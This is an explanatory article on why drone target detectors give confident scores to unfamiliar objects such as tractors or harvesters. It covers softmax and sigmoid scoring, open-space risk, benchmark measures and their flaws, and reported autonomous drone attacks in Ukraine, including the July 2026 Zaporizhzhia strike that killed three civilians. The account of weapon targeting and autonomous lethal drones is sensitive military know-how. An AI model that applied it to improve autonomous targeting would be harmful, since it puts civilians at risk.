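# Unfamiliar objects and confident errors in drone target recognition, and whether a small drone can reliably decline to engage

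## How a drone's target detector works and what counts as an unfamiliar object

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and identify military objects in images or other sensor data. On a small attack drone, the sensor is usually a video camera and the software is usually a neural network called a detector. The detector draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "tank" or "truck", and a score between 0 and 1. Developers set the list of classes before training, and it may have three entries or several dozen. An ordinary detector can output only those classes.

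A battlefield holds far more kinds of object than any detector's list of classes. When the camera passes over a tractor or a cow, the detector may report a tank, possibly with a high confidence score. This is an open-set error, in which the detector assigns a listed class to an object whose type is not on the list. A person who looks at the picture before the attack may catch the error, but if a drone picks its own target after losing its radio link, only its onboard computer can. Engineers therefore want detectors that can decline, which means withholding a target report or an attack when the evidence is too weak. Whether a small drone can do this reliably is a harder question, and the answer depends on how the detector turns a camera image into a target report.

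### From image to detections

A detector might have three classes: tank, truck and armoured personnel carrier. Each video frame enters the network as a grid of pixels, often shrunk to a few hundred on each side. The network's layers turn the pixels into features, which are numbers that respond to edges and textures in the early layers and to larger shapes, such as a wheel or a turret, in the later ones. These features come from training on images in which people have drawn and labelled boxes around objects.

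The network then produces candidate boxes, which mark regions that might hold an object. Two-stage detectors first propose these regions, then classify each one. One-stage detectors, which suit small computers because they are fast, make a prediction at every cell of several grids laid over the image. For a 640 by 640 pixel image and cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, that makes 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 candidates per frame, nearly all of them covering only grass or road.

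Each candidate has its own list of features, *f*. From it the network computes one logit per class, a raw number with no upper or lower limit:

z_k = w_k · f + b_k

Here w_k and b_k are weights that the network learned for class k. The logit is large when the features line up with the pattern that training tied to that class. One of two formulas then turns logits into scores:

softmax: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

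sigmoid: p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

Suppose a candidate has logits of 2 for tank, −1 for truck and −3 for personnel carrier. Softmax gives the tank 0.95 and sigmoid gives it 0.88. Now lower all three logits by 4, as if the evidence for every class were weaker. Softmax still gives the tank 0.95, because it depends only on the gaps between logits, while sigmoid drops to 0.12. Softmax always divides a total of 1 among the classes, even when the evidence for all of them is weak. Detectors that use it therefore usually add a "background" class, which can take most of the total when a box holds no object. Sigmoid scores each class separately and can give all of them a low score, but neither formula guarantees a low score for an object that wasn't in the training data.

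The detector next discards every candidate whose best score falls below a threshold, say 0.5. Several of the remaining candidates often cover the same vehicle. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this for the boxes that remain. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Some newer detectors learn to give one box per object and skip this step. The output is a short list of detections, each with a class, a score and box coordinates. The guidance software or the operator's screen normally receives only this list. The logits, the features and the thousands of rejected candidates are lost unless an engineer has arranged to keep them.

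### Measuring the errors

People test a detector by comparing its list with boxes they have drawn themselves. A report counts as a true positive (TP) if the class is right and the boxes overlap enough, and otherwise as a false positive (FP). A real target the detector missed is a false negative (FN), and a non-target it did not report is a true negative (TN).

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real targets that the detector finds.
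- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its reports that are right.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of non-targets that it wrongly reports.

Suppose a detector is tested on 100 tanks and 200 tractors, and it reports 95 of the tanks and 60 of the tractors as tanks. Its recall is 95%, its false-positive rate is 30%, and its precision is 95 out of 155, or 61%. If the test had 2,000 tractors instead, the same detector would report about 600 of them as tanks. Precision would fall to 14%, while recall and the false-positive rate would stay the same. Precision measured on one mix of objects is therefore a poor guide to precision in countryside with a different mix. The false-positive rate depends less on the mix, but calculating it requires non-targets that someone can count. Empty ground can't be counted this way, so ordinary detection papers tend to report precision, and the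 false-positive rate appears mostly where testers have a known collection of unfamiliar objects.

All of these figures depend on the threshold. A stricter one misses more tanks but lets through fewer tractors. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly drawn tank scores higher than a randomly drawn tractor. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. FPR95 is a single point on the same curve. It is the share of the other group that gets through when the threshold is set to keep 95% of the true cases. In the example it is 30%.

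A detector with a high AUROC can still accept many unfamiliar objects. If the scores for real targets and unfamiliar objects follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an FPR95 of about 43%, so a drone set to accept 95% of real targets would also accept more than two in five tractors. FPR95 is therefore more useful than AUROC for a drone that may attack what it accepts.

### What counts as unfamiliar

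An unfamiliar object is one whose type is not on the detector's class list. Papers also call such objects unknown, novel or out-of-distribution. Because class lists differ, an object can be unfamiliar to one detector but not to another. A tractor is unfamiliar to a detector whose classes are tanks, trucks and personnel carriers. If the detector instead has a single class called "vehicle", the tractor is not unfamiliar, and reporting it as a vehicle is correct. But a drone that treats every vehicle as a target could then attack the tractor.

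A cow is on neither list, and it looks much less like a tank than a tractor does. Researchers call the tractor a near unfamiliar object and the cow a far one. Near unfamiliar objects are generally harder to reject.

Whether a new armoured vehicle counts as unfamiliar depends on how the detector's classes are defined. If the classes are particular models, a new model is unfamiliar. If the class is "armoured vehicle", the new model belongs to it but looks different from the training examples. A burnt-out tank is a harder case, because the answer also depends on how people labelled the training images. If they labelled wrecks as tanks, a detector that reports the wreck as a tank is doing what it was trained to do, even though the attack wastes a drone. If they left wrecks unlabelled, the detector was trained to treat them as background. If the images contained no wrecks, whether to call this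 one an unfamiliar object or a damaged tank is a matter of taste.

A listed object seen in an unusual way is a separate problem. The right answer for a tank is still "tank" when it is under netting or seen from straight overhead. Photographs in *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026) show dark-green Ural and KAMAZ trucks that Russian crews painted with white stripes or swirls, including the wheels and tyres, to try to confuse Ukrainian AI-assisted drones. Distance also makes listed objects harder to recognise. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that developers have extended recognition range from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. At the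 far end of that range, a truck and a tractor may each cover only a small patch of pixels.

The detector should report the striped truck but not the tractor, yet both may produce features that differ from those in its training data. A drone that declined to engage whenever an image looked unusual would spare the tractor but also fail to engage the truck.

A detector can respond to an unfamiliar object in three ways. It may ignore the object, because every class score stays below the threshold or the background class scores highest. It may flag the object as unknown, which requires an extra output that ordinary detectors lack. Or it may report the object as a target. Ignoring the object is correct if it is a cow, but means missing a target if it is a new armoured vehicle. Ignored objects also play no part in later decisions, so a drone whose detector has only vehicle classes cannot take account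 of people standing next to a vehicle. If the detector flags an object as unknown, the drone can ask an operator or, without a radio link, break off or search elsewhere.

### Who picks the target

The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that Russia and Ukraine have put growing effort into drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), the two armies have used machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock onto a target that an operator has already chosen.

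Locking on is easier than recognition because the software only has to find the same object again in each new frame, without knowing what it is. CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes a typical case. A Ukrainian commander sees a vehicle on his screen and orders a strike, a drone takes off about 20 km away, and the lock holds despite a poor radio link. Interceptors that hunt other drones work similarly. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, described one whose operator picks a target with one click, after which the drone flies out, recognises the attacking Shahed and homes in on it (InternetUA, *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини*, 2026). An open-set error can do only limited harm as long as a person has looked at the target first.

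Some drones can attack without an operator. An officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov told Altman that the AI on the unit's long-range drones, including the American-made Hornet, can recognise a type of target and attack it by itself. The unit's policy is that the operator alone decides. Soldiers of the Khartiia brigade say the Bumblebee, made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, picks out a particular target, locks on and follows it to impact with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). In both cases, any limit on attacking without an operator is a rule that the unit can change.

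There is less evidence that drones have used this freedom. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, in which ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. The claim comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukraine officially says it fields no system that can select and attack targets without a human, but Meduza reported that Fedorov has said Ukrainian forces are testing such systems in Crimea.

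The main Russian case is the V2U, a strike drone that Russia had "likely" fielded as a fully autonomous weapon, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026). Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured V2Us found no equipment for operator control but enough computing power for recognition software, and observers had seen the drones select targets on their own. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that by October 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as the next year.

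### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The best-documented attack by a drone of this kind took place on 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. A Russian Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Most of what outsiders know about the attack comes from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August.

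Ukrainian air defence officials supplied the account of the flight. The drone came in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. Specialists who examined the wreckage of this and other Molniyas found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, Meduza reported in its summary of the investigation. They also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data on the modules was not encrypted, so the specialists could see the terrain images used for navigation and the code that listed the kinds of object the drone had learned to attack, in effect its class list. From this they concluded that operators had programmed the flight to the petrol station and that the software chose the final aim point on arrival, looking for objects such as propane tanks.

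Independent checks have covered only part of this account. The newspaper's reporters photographed the modules in two other drones of the same type, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that caused the deaths. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin and denied selling it in Russia, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The claim that the drone chose its own target therefore depends on the Ukrainian examination. Radio silence and a missing antenna are evidence against a pilot on a radio link, but a drone flying to stored coordinates without looking for a target would leave the same traces, so the evidence for target selection is the recognition code.

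Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. CSIS's April study had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, so her claim holds only if those casualties were not deaths or were not documented.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way to its chosen target, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Nothing in the published findings suggests that the detector mistook an unfamiliar object for a propane tank. The drone was heading for a petrol station after correctly detecting the kind of object it had been trained to find. The case therefore shows autonomous target choice, not an open-set error.

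## Why the score stays high for an object never seen in training

Suppose a detector has the classes tank, armoured carrier and truck, and the drone carrying it flies over a combine harvester. The harvester has a large metal body and a long tube for unloading grain, and like some real models it runs on tracks. The network gives it logits of 5 for tank, 2 for carrier and 1 for truck. Softmax turns the first of these into a score:

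exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(2) + exp(1)) = 148.4 / (148.4 + 7.4 + 2.7) = 0.94

A real tank in the next field has logits of 8, 5 and 4. Each is 3 higher than the harvester's, so the evidence for "tank" is much stronger. The score is still 0.94 because it depends only on the gaps between the logits, which are the same for both objects. No threshold on this score can therefore accept the tank and reject the harvester.

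Sigmoid hardly helps here because it gives the tank 0.9997 and the harvester 0.993, which both pass any ordinary threshold. The raw logits separate the two objects better than the scores do, and the energy score and similar remedies rely on this.

The softmax score for a tank can rise even when the evidence for a tank stays the same. If the harvester looked less like a carrier or a truck, its logits might be 5, 0 and −1, and its tank score would rise to 0.99. Bendale and Boult (2015) suggested in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that this partly explains "fooling images", artificial pictures that look like nothing in particular but get very high scores. Such an image can get a higher score for one class by lowering the logits for the others.

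Ordinary classifier training does nothing to keep the score low for an unfamiliar object. For each labelled object, training adjusts the weights to raise the score of the correct class. If no harvester appears in the training images, the model is never penalized for the scores it gives one. The score is best read as a conditional estimate that if the object is a tank, a carrier or a truck, it is probably a tank. That estimate may be sensible for a harvester. The mistake is the closed-set assumption that the object must be one of the three.

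### Open space

A candidate box's features can be treated as coordinates that place the object in a space with one axis per feature. Training examples fill small parts of this space, but the classifier assigns a class to every point, including those in regions that contained no training data.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave this problem a formal definition. They called the region far from known examples open space, and defined the open-space risk of a classifier f for one class as

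R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 wherever the classifier reports the class and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space that the classifier assigns to the class, and S is a large ball containing both O and the class's training examples. The ratio is the share of the space assigned to the class that has no training example nearby.

In a simple case with one feature, the truck examples lie between 0 and 2 and the tank examples between 4 and 6. A classifier with its boundary midway, at 3, labels everything above 3 a tank. If the space is counted up to 103, the tank region is 100 units long. Points within 1 unit of a tank example count as supported and the rest as open, so 96 of those units are open and the risk, the open share of the region, is 0.96. A second boundary at 8 would shorten the region to 5 units, of which 1 is open, and cut the risk to 0.2. Scheirer and colleagues built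 a classifier on this principle. In their illustration, an ordinary boundary separates dogs from frogs and birds but leaves a raccoon on the dogs' side, and a second boundary beyond the dogs excludes the raccoon.

The number depends on how large a ball one draws and what distance counts as far, and Scheirer and colleagues offered the formula as only one possible definition. The number is also not a probability of error, because real objects are not spread evenly over feature space. The formula is useful because it shows that ordinary training puts a boundary between tanks and trucks but does not limit how far the tank region extends away from that boundary.

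Bendale and Boult argued for measuring distance from known data between features rather than pixels. Their method compares the network's outputs for an object with the average for the class it most resembles, and rejects objects far from that average. They acknowledged that it may still accept a close relative of a known class, or an object too small in the picture to distinguish well. A drone looking for vehicles from a kilometre away will encounter objects of each kind, and some that are both.

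### Four detector designs

A detector can accept a harvester even though it rejects nearly all of its candidate boxes. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) sorted detectors into four designs by how they reject boxes, and found a gap in each design's ability to reject unfamiliar objects.

Early detectors such as OverFeat had no background class. They slid a window across the image and, at every position, assigned the listed classes probabilities that summed to 1, so even a patch of grass was scored as if it were one of those classes. Developers have abandoned this design because it produces too many false detections.

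Faster R-CNN, most other two-stage detectors and the one-stage detector SSD add a background class. Its training examples are boxes that contain no listed object, mostly grass, sky, road and buildings. The detector computes the background logit from the same features as the other logits. In training images, a large metal body on tracks nearly always belonged to a listed vehicle, so the features it produces are likely to lower the background logit. If the harvester's background logit is 0, adding the background class lowers its tank score only from 0.94 to 0.93. Dhamija and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on a standard set of 20 classes that includes cows but not elephants, and the detector labeled an elephant as a cow with a score of 0.96.

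Common practice weakens the background class further. Dhamija and colleagues point out that these detectors do not check whether background has the highest score, because background can outscore the correct class even on real targets. Instead, they compare each class's score with the threshold separately. This makes no difference at a threshold above 0.5, since only one class can have more than half the total score. At a threshold of 0.2, a detector may report a tank with a score of 0.3 even though background scored 0.6.

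More background examples would help with the objects they show, but no dataset can cover everything that isn't a tank. The examples also have little in common. In *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that a single extra class groups animals, vehicles and everything else together. In a small test on photographs, they got much better results with as many artificial "unknown" classes as known ones. Doubling the number of artificial classes added little accuracy but increased computing time by 60%.

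Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection of unfamiliar inputs without assumptions about which ones will occur. Whatever rule a detector uses to accept objects, some unfamiliar object could satisfy it. Developers therefore have to assume which non-targets the drone will encounter, and assumptions made for Ukrainian farmland may be wrong for a port.

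The one-versus-rest design drops the background class and scores each listed class separately as a yes-or-no decision. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, uses this design with sigmoid scores. It suits boxes that hold several things, such as a person on a chair with a cat, because several classes can score high. It also allows every class to score low, which is the right result for a harvester. But the "yes" side of each boundary still includes space far from any training example, and the harvester's logit of 5 puts it well on the "yes" side for "tank". In one case, RetinaNet labelled an unlisted object a cow with a score of 0.77.

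Dhamija and colleagues examined versions of YOLO, a family of fast one-stage detectors, that combine the class scores with an objectness score, which is meant to estimate whether a box contains any of the known objects. They found that objectness was also high for many unknown objects. A harvester is compact and has clear edges against a field, so its objectness score may well be 0.9, and multiplying its sigmoid score of 0.993 by 0.9 still gives 0.89. Some later versions, including YOLOv8, have no separate objectness output and are in effect one-versus-rest detectors.

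### Scores far from the training data

Open-space risk describes how much territory a class has, but not the scores the network gives there. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks, scores rise with distance from the training examples.

The family consists of networks whose units apply the function max(0, t), known as ReLU, or a close variant of it. Such a network is piecewise linear. Its input space splits into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are z = Vx + a, where x is the input, V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a list of constants. The theorem assumes that V never has two identical rows, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect normally trained networks to meet. Then for almost any input x and any small number ε,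 there is a factor α and a class k such that

softmax_k(αx) ≥ 1 − ε

As α grows, the score of class k tends to 1.

The proof is easy to follow when the input is a single number x. Each logit is then a line with a finite number of bends. Beyond the last bend every logit is straight, and the one with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin. Suppose that the tank logit there is 0.5x and the truck logit is 0.3x + 1, so the gap is 0.2x − 1. With only these two classes, the tank score is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), which is 0.73 at x = 10, 0.993 at x = 30 and 0.99998 at x = 60. With many inputs, the same argument applies along a ray from the origin. The regions where the logits are linear are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one, and the logits along it are straight lines from then on.

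Rescaling the logits does not help, because dividing them all by 10 only means going ten times as far along the ray to get the same score. The theorem extends only partly to sigmoid detectors. A sigmoid score tends to 1 if its logit keeps increasing along the ray, but all the scores tend to 0 if every logit keeps decreasing. Many recent detectors also replace ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function that behaves almost like ReLU for large inputs. Similar results are therefore likely for SiLU, but this proof does not cover it.

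Whether a classifier is highly confident far from its training data depends on its architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose outputs depend on distance from stored training examples, gives every class nearly the same score once an input is far enough away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) showed that a ReLU network can achieve something similar with an extra class designed to outscore the others far from the data.

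The theorem's main limitation for a camera is that photographs cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, because normalized pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues say the theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason, but they tested whether the effect carries over. They scaled up images of random noise until a network gave each one 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. Across four networks, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence. A valid image can therefore be far enough from the training data for the problem to appear, at least if someone constructs it.

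In a second experiment, Hein and colleagues retrained a ten-class classifier of everyday photographs to give low scores to noise. Its average top score on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten classes, but its average on photographs of a hundred other kinds of object stayed at 0.76. The theorem explains high scores for inputs far from anything in training. Retraining lowered those scores but not the scores for unfamiliar objects in normal-looking photographs, and a harvester falls into this second group.

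### Missing features and ignored features

The harvester's score in the opening example depends on the features that contribute to its tank logit. The table lists these features with invented values. Each contribution is the feature's strength times its weight, and the contributions add up to the logit.

| Feature | Weight for "tank" | Strength in tank | Strength in harvester | Contribution, tank | Contribution, harvester |
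|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long tube | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Large metal body | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Turret | 1.25 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Rotating reel | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Logit** | | | | **8** | **5** |

Real features don't have such names, and one may respond to a complicated mixture of patterns, but the score is calculated the same way and has the same two weaknesses. The harvester loses points only where a tank's features are missing or weaker, 2.5 for the turret and 0.5 for the tube. Its reel is the clearest sign that it is not a tank, but does not affect the score.

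Dietterich and Guyer (*The Familiarity Hypothesis*, 2022) proposed that methods based on logits succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. In a network trained on six classes of small photographs, a known object activated about 10 features above a set level, while an object from one of four classes left out of training activated about 6.

They then tested whether the missing features were ones that respond to the objects themselves. They blurred only the object in each picture and recorded which features changed, which let them divide any fall in a logit among different types of feature. In the unfamiliar image with the lowest top logit, features that normally respond to the object and support its class accounted for a loss of 6.2. Features that become active when an expected pattern is absent lowered the logit by another 1.1, and all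 the others by about 0.2. Across 857 unfamiliar images, the first type of feature explained nearly all the variation in the top logit.

The method fails for some unfamiliar images in the same data. In those with the highest logits, the familiar features contributed more than they did in an average known object. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confuse new categories with similar known ones at high confidence. By this account, a cow should get low logits for all three vehicle classes, a wheeled tractor will share many features with a truck, and a tracked excavator with its boom raised may get a higher tank logit than the harvester.

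The hypothesis also predicts the opposite error, in which a known object looks unfamiliar because part of it is hidden. Dietterich and Guyer confirmed this by blurring pictures of known objects. The AUROC for telling known objects from unfamiliar ones fell from an already low 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. In the table, a net that hides the turret and reduces the barrel's contribution by 0.5 leaves a real tank with a logit of 5, the same as the harvester's. A threshold on the raw logit would then have to accept both or reject both.

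These experiments used image classifiers and mostly small pictures, so they support the hypothesis for detectors only indirectly. Dietterich and Guyer recommend scoring each detected object separately, because a familiar object in a picture can hide an unfamiliar one beside it. A detector already does this, but its boxes may overlap, and the box around a tractor parked against a tank will contain some of the tank.

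*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer explanation for cases like the reel in the last row of the table, called the attenuation hypothesis. Training a network to tell known classes apart gives each class small weights on many features that matter for other classes. The small weights attenuate those features, which then barely affect the class's logit, even though an unusual response in them may be good evidence that the object is unknown. An unknown object may also activate such a feature so strongly that it adds to the logit despite the small weight.

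Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate this with one class from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. They compared 40 pictures of that class with the unknown pictures that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the known pictures and 8.14 for the unknown. Their score, which also compares an object's features with the class average before and after weighting, separated the groups more clearly, at 0.65 against 0.37.

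Removing parts of the score gave mixed support for the claim that both kinds of feature are needed. Rabinowitz and colleagues used a measure that rewards naming known objects correctly and rejecting unknown ones. On a set of unknown images chosen to avoid ImageNet's classes, an older network called ResNet-50 reached 0.37 with weighted features alone, 0.68 with unweighted features alone and 0.69 with both. For the much larger Hiera-H, all three figures were about 0.81. Unweighted features clearly held extra information in the older network, but in both networks, combining the two kinds added very little over unweighted features alone.

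Dietterich and Guyer had less success with unweighted features. On their six-class task, a standard measure of distance from each class's average features had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.88 for the highest logit. The distance measure also did worse than the highest logit in a network trained on a thousand classes, so the number of classes does not explain the whole disagreement. The two groups used different networks and different measures of similarity, and how useful the unweighted features are probably depends on both.

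A detector can only use a feature that exists. A network trained only on tanks, carriers and trucks is unlikely to form a feature for a harvester's reel, although one first trained on a large general collection of photographs may already have a similar one. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten classes and another on those ten plus 80 more, then ignored the 80 extra outputs when testing for unfamiliar objects. The AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the unfamiliar objects came from ten other classes that neither network had seen. A drone's developers could do the same with tractors, cranes and buses, even if the guidance software never used those outputs.

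## How often detectors report unfamiliar objects as known ones

Most measurements of open-set errors come from everyday photographs of animals, furniture and street scenes. Researchers train a detector on a fixed list of classes, run it on pictures of other objects and record the results. Detectors with no effective way to reject unfamiliar objects report between 4% and 45% of them as a listed class. The rate is usually highest for objects that resemble a listed class, but it also depends on the detector and on what the researchers count.

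### Five measures

Suppose the test images contain 100 listed vehicles and 50 tractors, and the detector has an extra output for "unknown". It correctly reports 90 of the vehicles and makes 10 false vehicle reports on empty ground. It reports 15 of the tractors as listed vehicles, flags 10 as unknown and ignores the other 25. It also flags 5 bushes as unknown.

- Absolute open-set error (A-OSE) is the number of unfamiliar objects reported as a listed class: 15.
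- Normalised open-set error (nOSE) = A-OSE / all unfamiliar objects = 15/50 = 30%.
- Unknown recall = unfamiliar objects flagged as unknown / all unfamiliar objects = 10/50 = 20%.
- Unknown precision = correct "unknown" flags / all "unknown" flags = 10/15 = 67%.
- Wilderness impact (WI) = A-OSE / (TP + FP) = 15/(90 + 10) = 0.15. Here TP and FP are the true and false reports of listed classes, leaving out those that unfamiliar objects caused.

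WI measures how much precision falls when unfamiliar objects appear. Precision is 90/100 without the tractors and 90/115 with them. WI is the first figure divided by the second, minus 1, which gives 0.15. With 500 tractors and the same detector, A-OSE would rise to 150 and WI to 1.5, while nOSE would stay at 30%. For a drone, nOSE is the most useful of the five because it gives the chance that a given tractor is reported as a target.

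Each measure is easy to misread on its own. A detector can raise its unknown recall by flagging almost everything, so *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) limits each detector to 100 boxes per image. A-OSE and WI do not count real targets that the detector wrongly flags as unknown, and they also depend on the score threshold. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, found that earlier studies had computed A-OSE from every box scoring at least 0.05, and that changing the threshold changed the ranking of methods.

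*Open-set object detection* (Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues, 2024) compared several detectors on photographs containing only unfamiliar objects. The absolute open-set error (A-OSE), which counts unfamiliar objects reported as known ones, was 1,536 for OpenDet and 21,022 for OW-DETR. Both detectors can flag unknown objects. The same score can mean different things in different detectors, so OW-DETR is not necessarily 14 times as dangerous.

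### The first open-set tests

Dhamija and colleagues proposed WI and the first test protocol for open-set detection. They trained detectors on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on objects outside those classes, such as the elephant that Faster R-CNN classified as a cow. In the same example, the detector also reported a horse with a confidence of 0.93.

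Dhamija and colleagues needed a new protocol because ordinary tests don't separate unfamiliar objects reported as known ones from background reported as an object. In one of their pictures, a detector reported a train in empty background with a score of 0.86. This error and the elephant error both lower precision, but they may need different remedies. More pictures of scenery could fix the train error but would do little for the elephant. They also argued that good results on standard test sets overestimate how well a detector will work elsewhere, because few unfamiliar objects have been deliberately added to those sets.

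Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv2 responded differently to unknown objects. In the published examples, Faster R-CNN gave higher scores than RetinaNet, but there are too few examples to rank the detectors. Dhamija and colleagues concluded that the problem was far from solved, even for detectors with a background class.

### Flaws in a widely used benchmark

Many later studies used a benchmark that Du and colleagues published in 2022 together with VOS, a method of training detectors on artificial outliers. The benchmark uses detectors trained on either the VOC classes or those of BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes, and runs them on pictures from two large general collections, COCO and OpenImages. These pictures are supposed to contain none of the classes the detector was trained on, so every detection in them counts as wrong. AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a score separates these detections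 from detections in ordinary test pictures.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, inspected the pictures and found that many did contain VOC classes. People or parts of people appeared in 106 of them and dining tables in 142. The tables were easy to overlook because the labels often covered only the cutlery and food on them. If a detector correctly reported a person in one of these pictures, the benchmark counted an error, and it penalized any score that correctly treated the person as familiar.

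Pictures with no detections did not affect the results. Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes detected nothing in 59% of the OpenImages pictures and 45% of the COCO pictures, so the published AUROC and FPR95 for the OpenImages set came from only about 40% of its pictures. Even the detections that counted were not always on the unfamiliar object. In one picture, the detector missed the camels and wrongly reported a car, and the benchmark recorded only the car.

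The chance that a drone reports a tractor as a target is roughly the chance that its detector draws a box around the tractor and gives it a listed class, multiplied by the chance that a later check accepts the report. FPR95 estimates only the second chance, so it doesn't measure how often the detector draws boxes around unfamiliar objects.

### Near, far and farther objects

Montoya and colleagues built a corrected benchmark of 7,767 pictures. Software removed pictures with labelled examples of listed classes, and people then checked the rest for unlabelled examples. For detectors trained on VOC, the researchers divided the pictures into near and far sets. The near sets contain objects that resemble a VOC class, such as zebras (similar to horses), foxes and bears (dogs), leopards (cats), laptops (televisions) and beds (couches). The far sets contain everything else.

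They did not make this division for detectors trained on driving scenes, because nearly everything in the pictures differed from a street scene. They called these sets "farther". Comparing the pictures with CLIP, a network that places similar images close together, supported the three levels.

The tests covered Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a newer detector without non-maximum suppression. Each detector first discarded boxes below the confidence threshold that worked best for its listed classes. Each test then used one of about a dozen unfamiliarity scores to relabel some of the remaining boxes as unknown, with a cutoff that kept 95% of detections from the ordinary test pictures. Some scores led to almost no relabelling, so their results show roughly what each detector does without an unfamiliarity check. For those scores, the table gives the share of unfamiliar objects reported as a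 listed class.

| Test set | Training data | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | VOC | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| OpenImages, near | VOC | 35% | 34% | 32% |
| COCO, far | VOC | 21% | 23% | 8% |
| OpenImages, far | VOC | 13% | 16% | 16% |
| COCO, farther | Driving scenes | 4% | 5% | 29% |
| OpenImages, farther | Driving scenes | 4% | 5% | 21% |

When trained on VOC, all three detectors reported near objects as listed ones about two to three times as often as they did far objects. Single cases in other studies fit this pattern. For example, in *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024), Faster R-CNN labeled a goat as a cow.

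The drop to 4% or 5% on the farther sets may not be due to dissimilarity alone, because the detectors had different training data and a different class list. RT-DETR did not show the drop, reporting 29% of the farther COCO objects as listed classes, compared with 24% of near ones. All three detectors were about equally accurate on the listed classes in driving scenes, so poor accuracy on those classes does not explain RT-DETR's result. Detectors usually report dissimilar objects as known ones less often, but a developer can't assume that a particular detector will ignore them.

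Few unfamiliar objects were correctly labeled "unknown". Averaged over detectors, unfamiliarity scores correctly flagged about 14% of near objects. For farther objects, scores based on the detector's outputs, alone or combined with features, flagged about 3%, and scores based on features alone flagged about 9%. The detectors drew no box around most of the others. Without an effective check, Faster R-CNN drew no box around about 55% of the near COCO objects and 95% of the farther ones. An unfamiliarity score can relabel only boxes the detector has already drawn, so even a perfect score would not have found these objects. A lower detection threshold would produce more boxes to check, but also more false reports.

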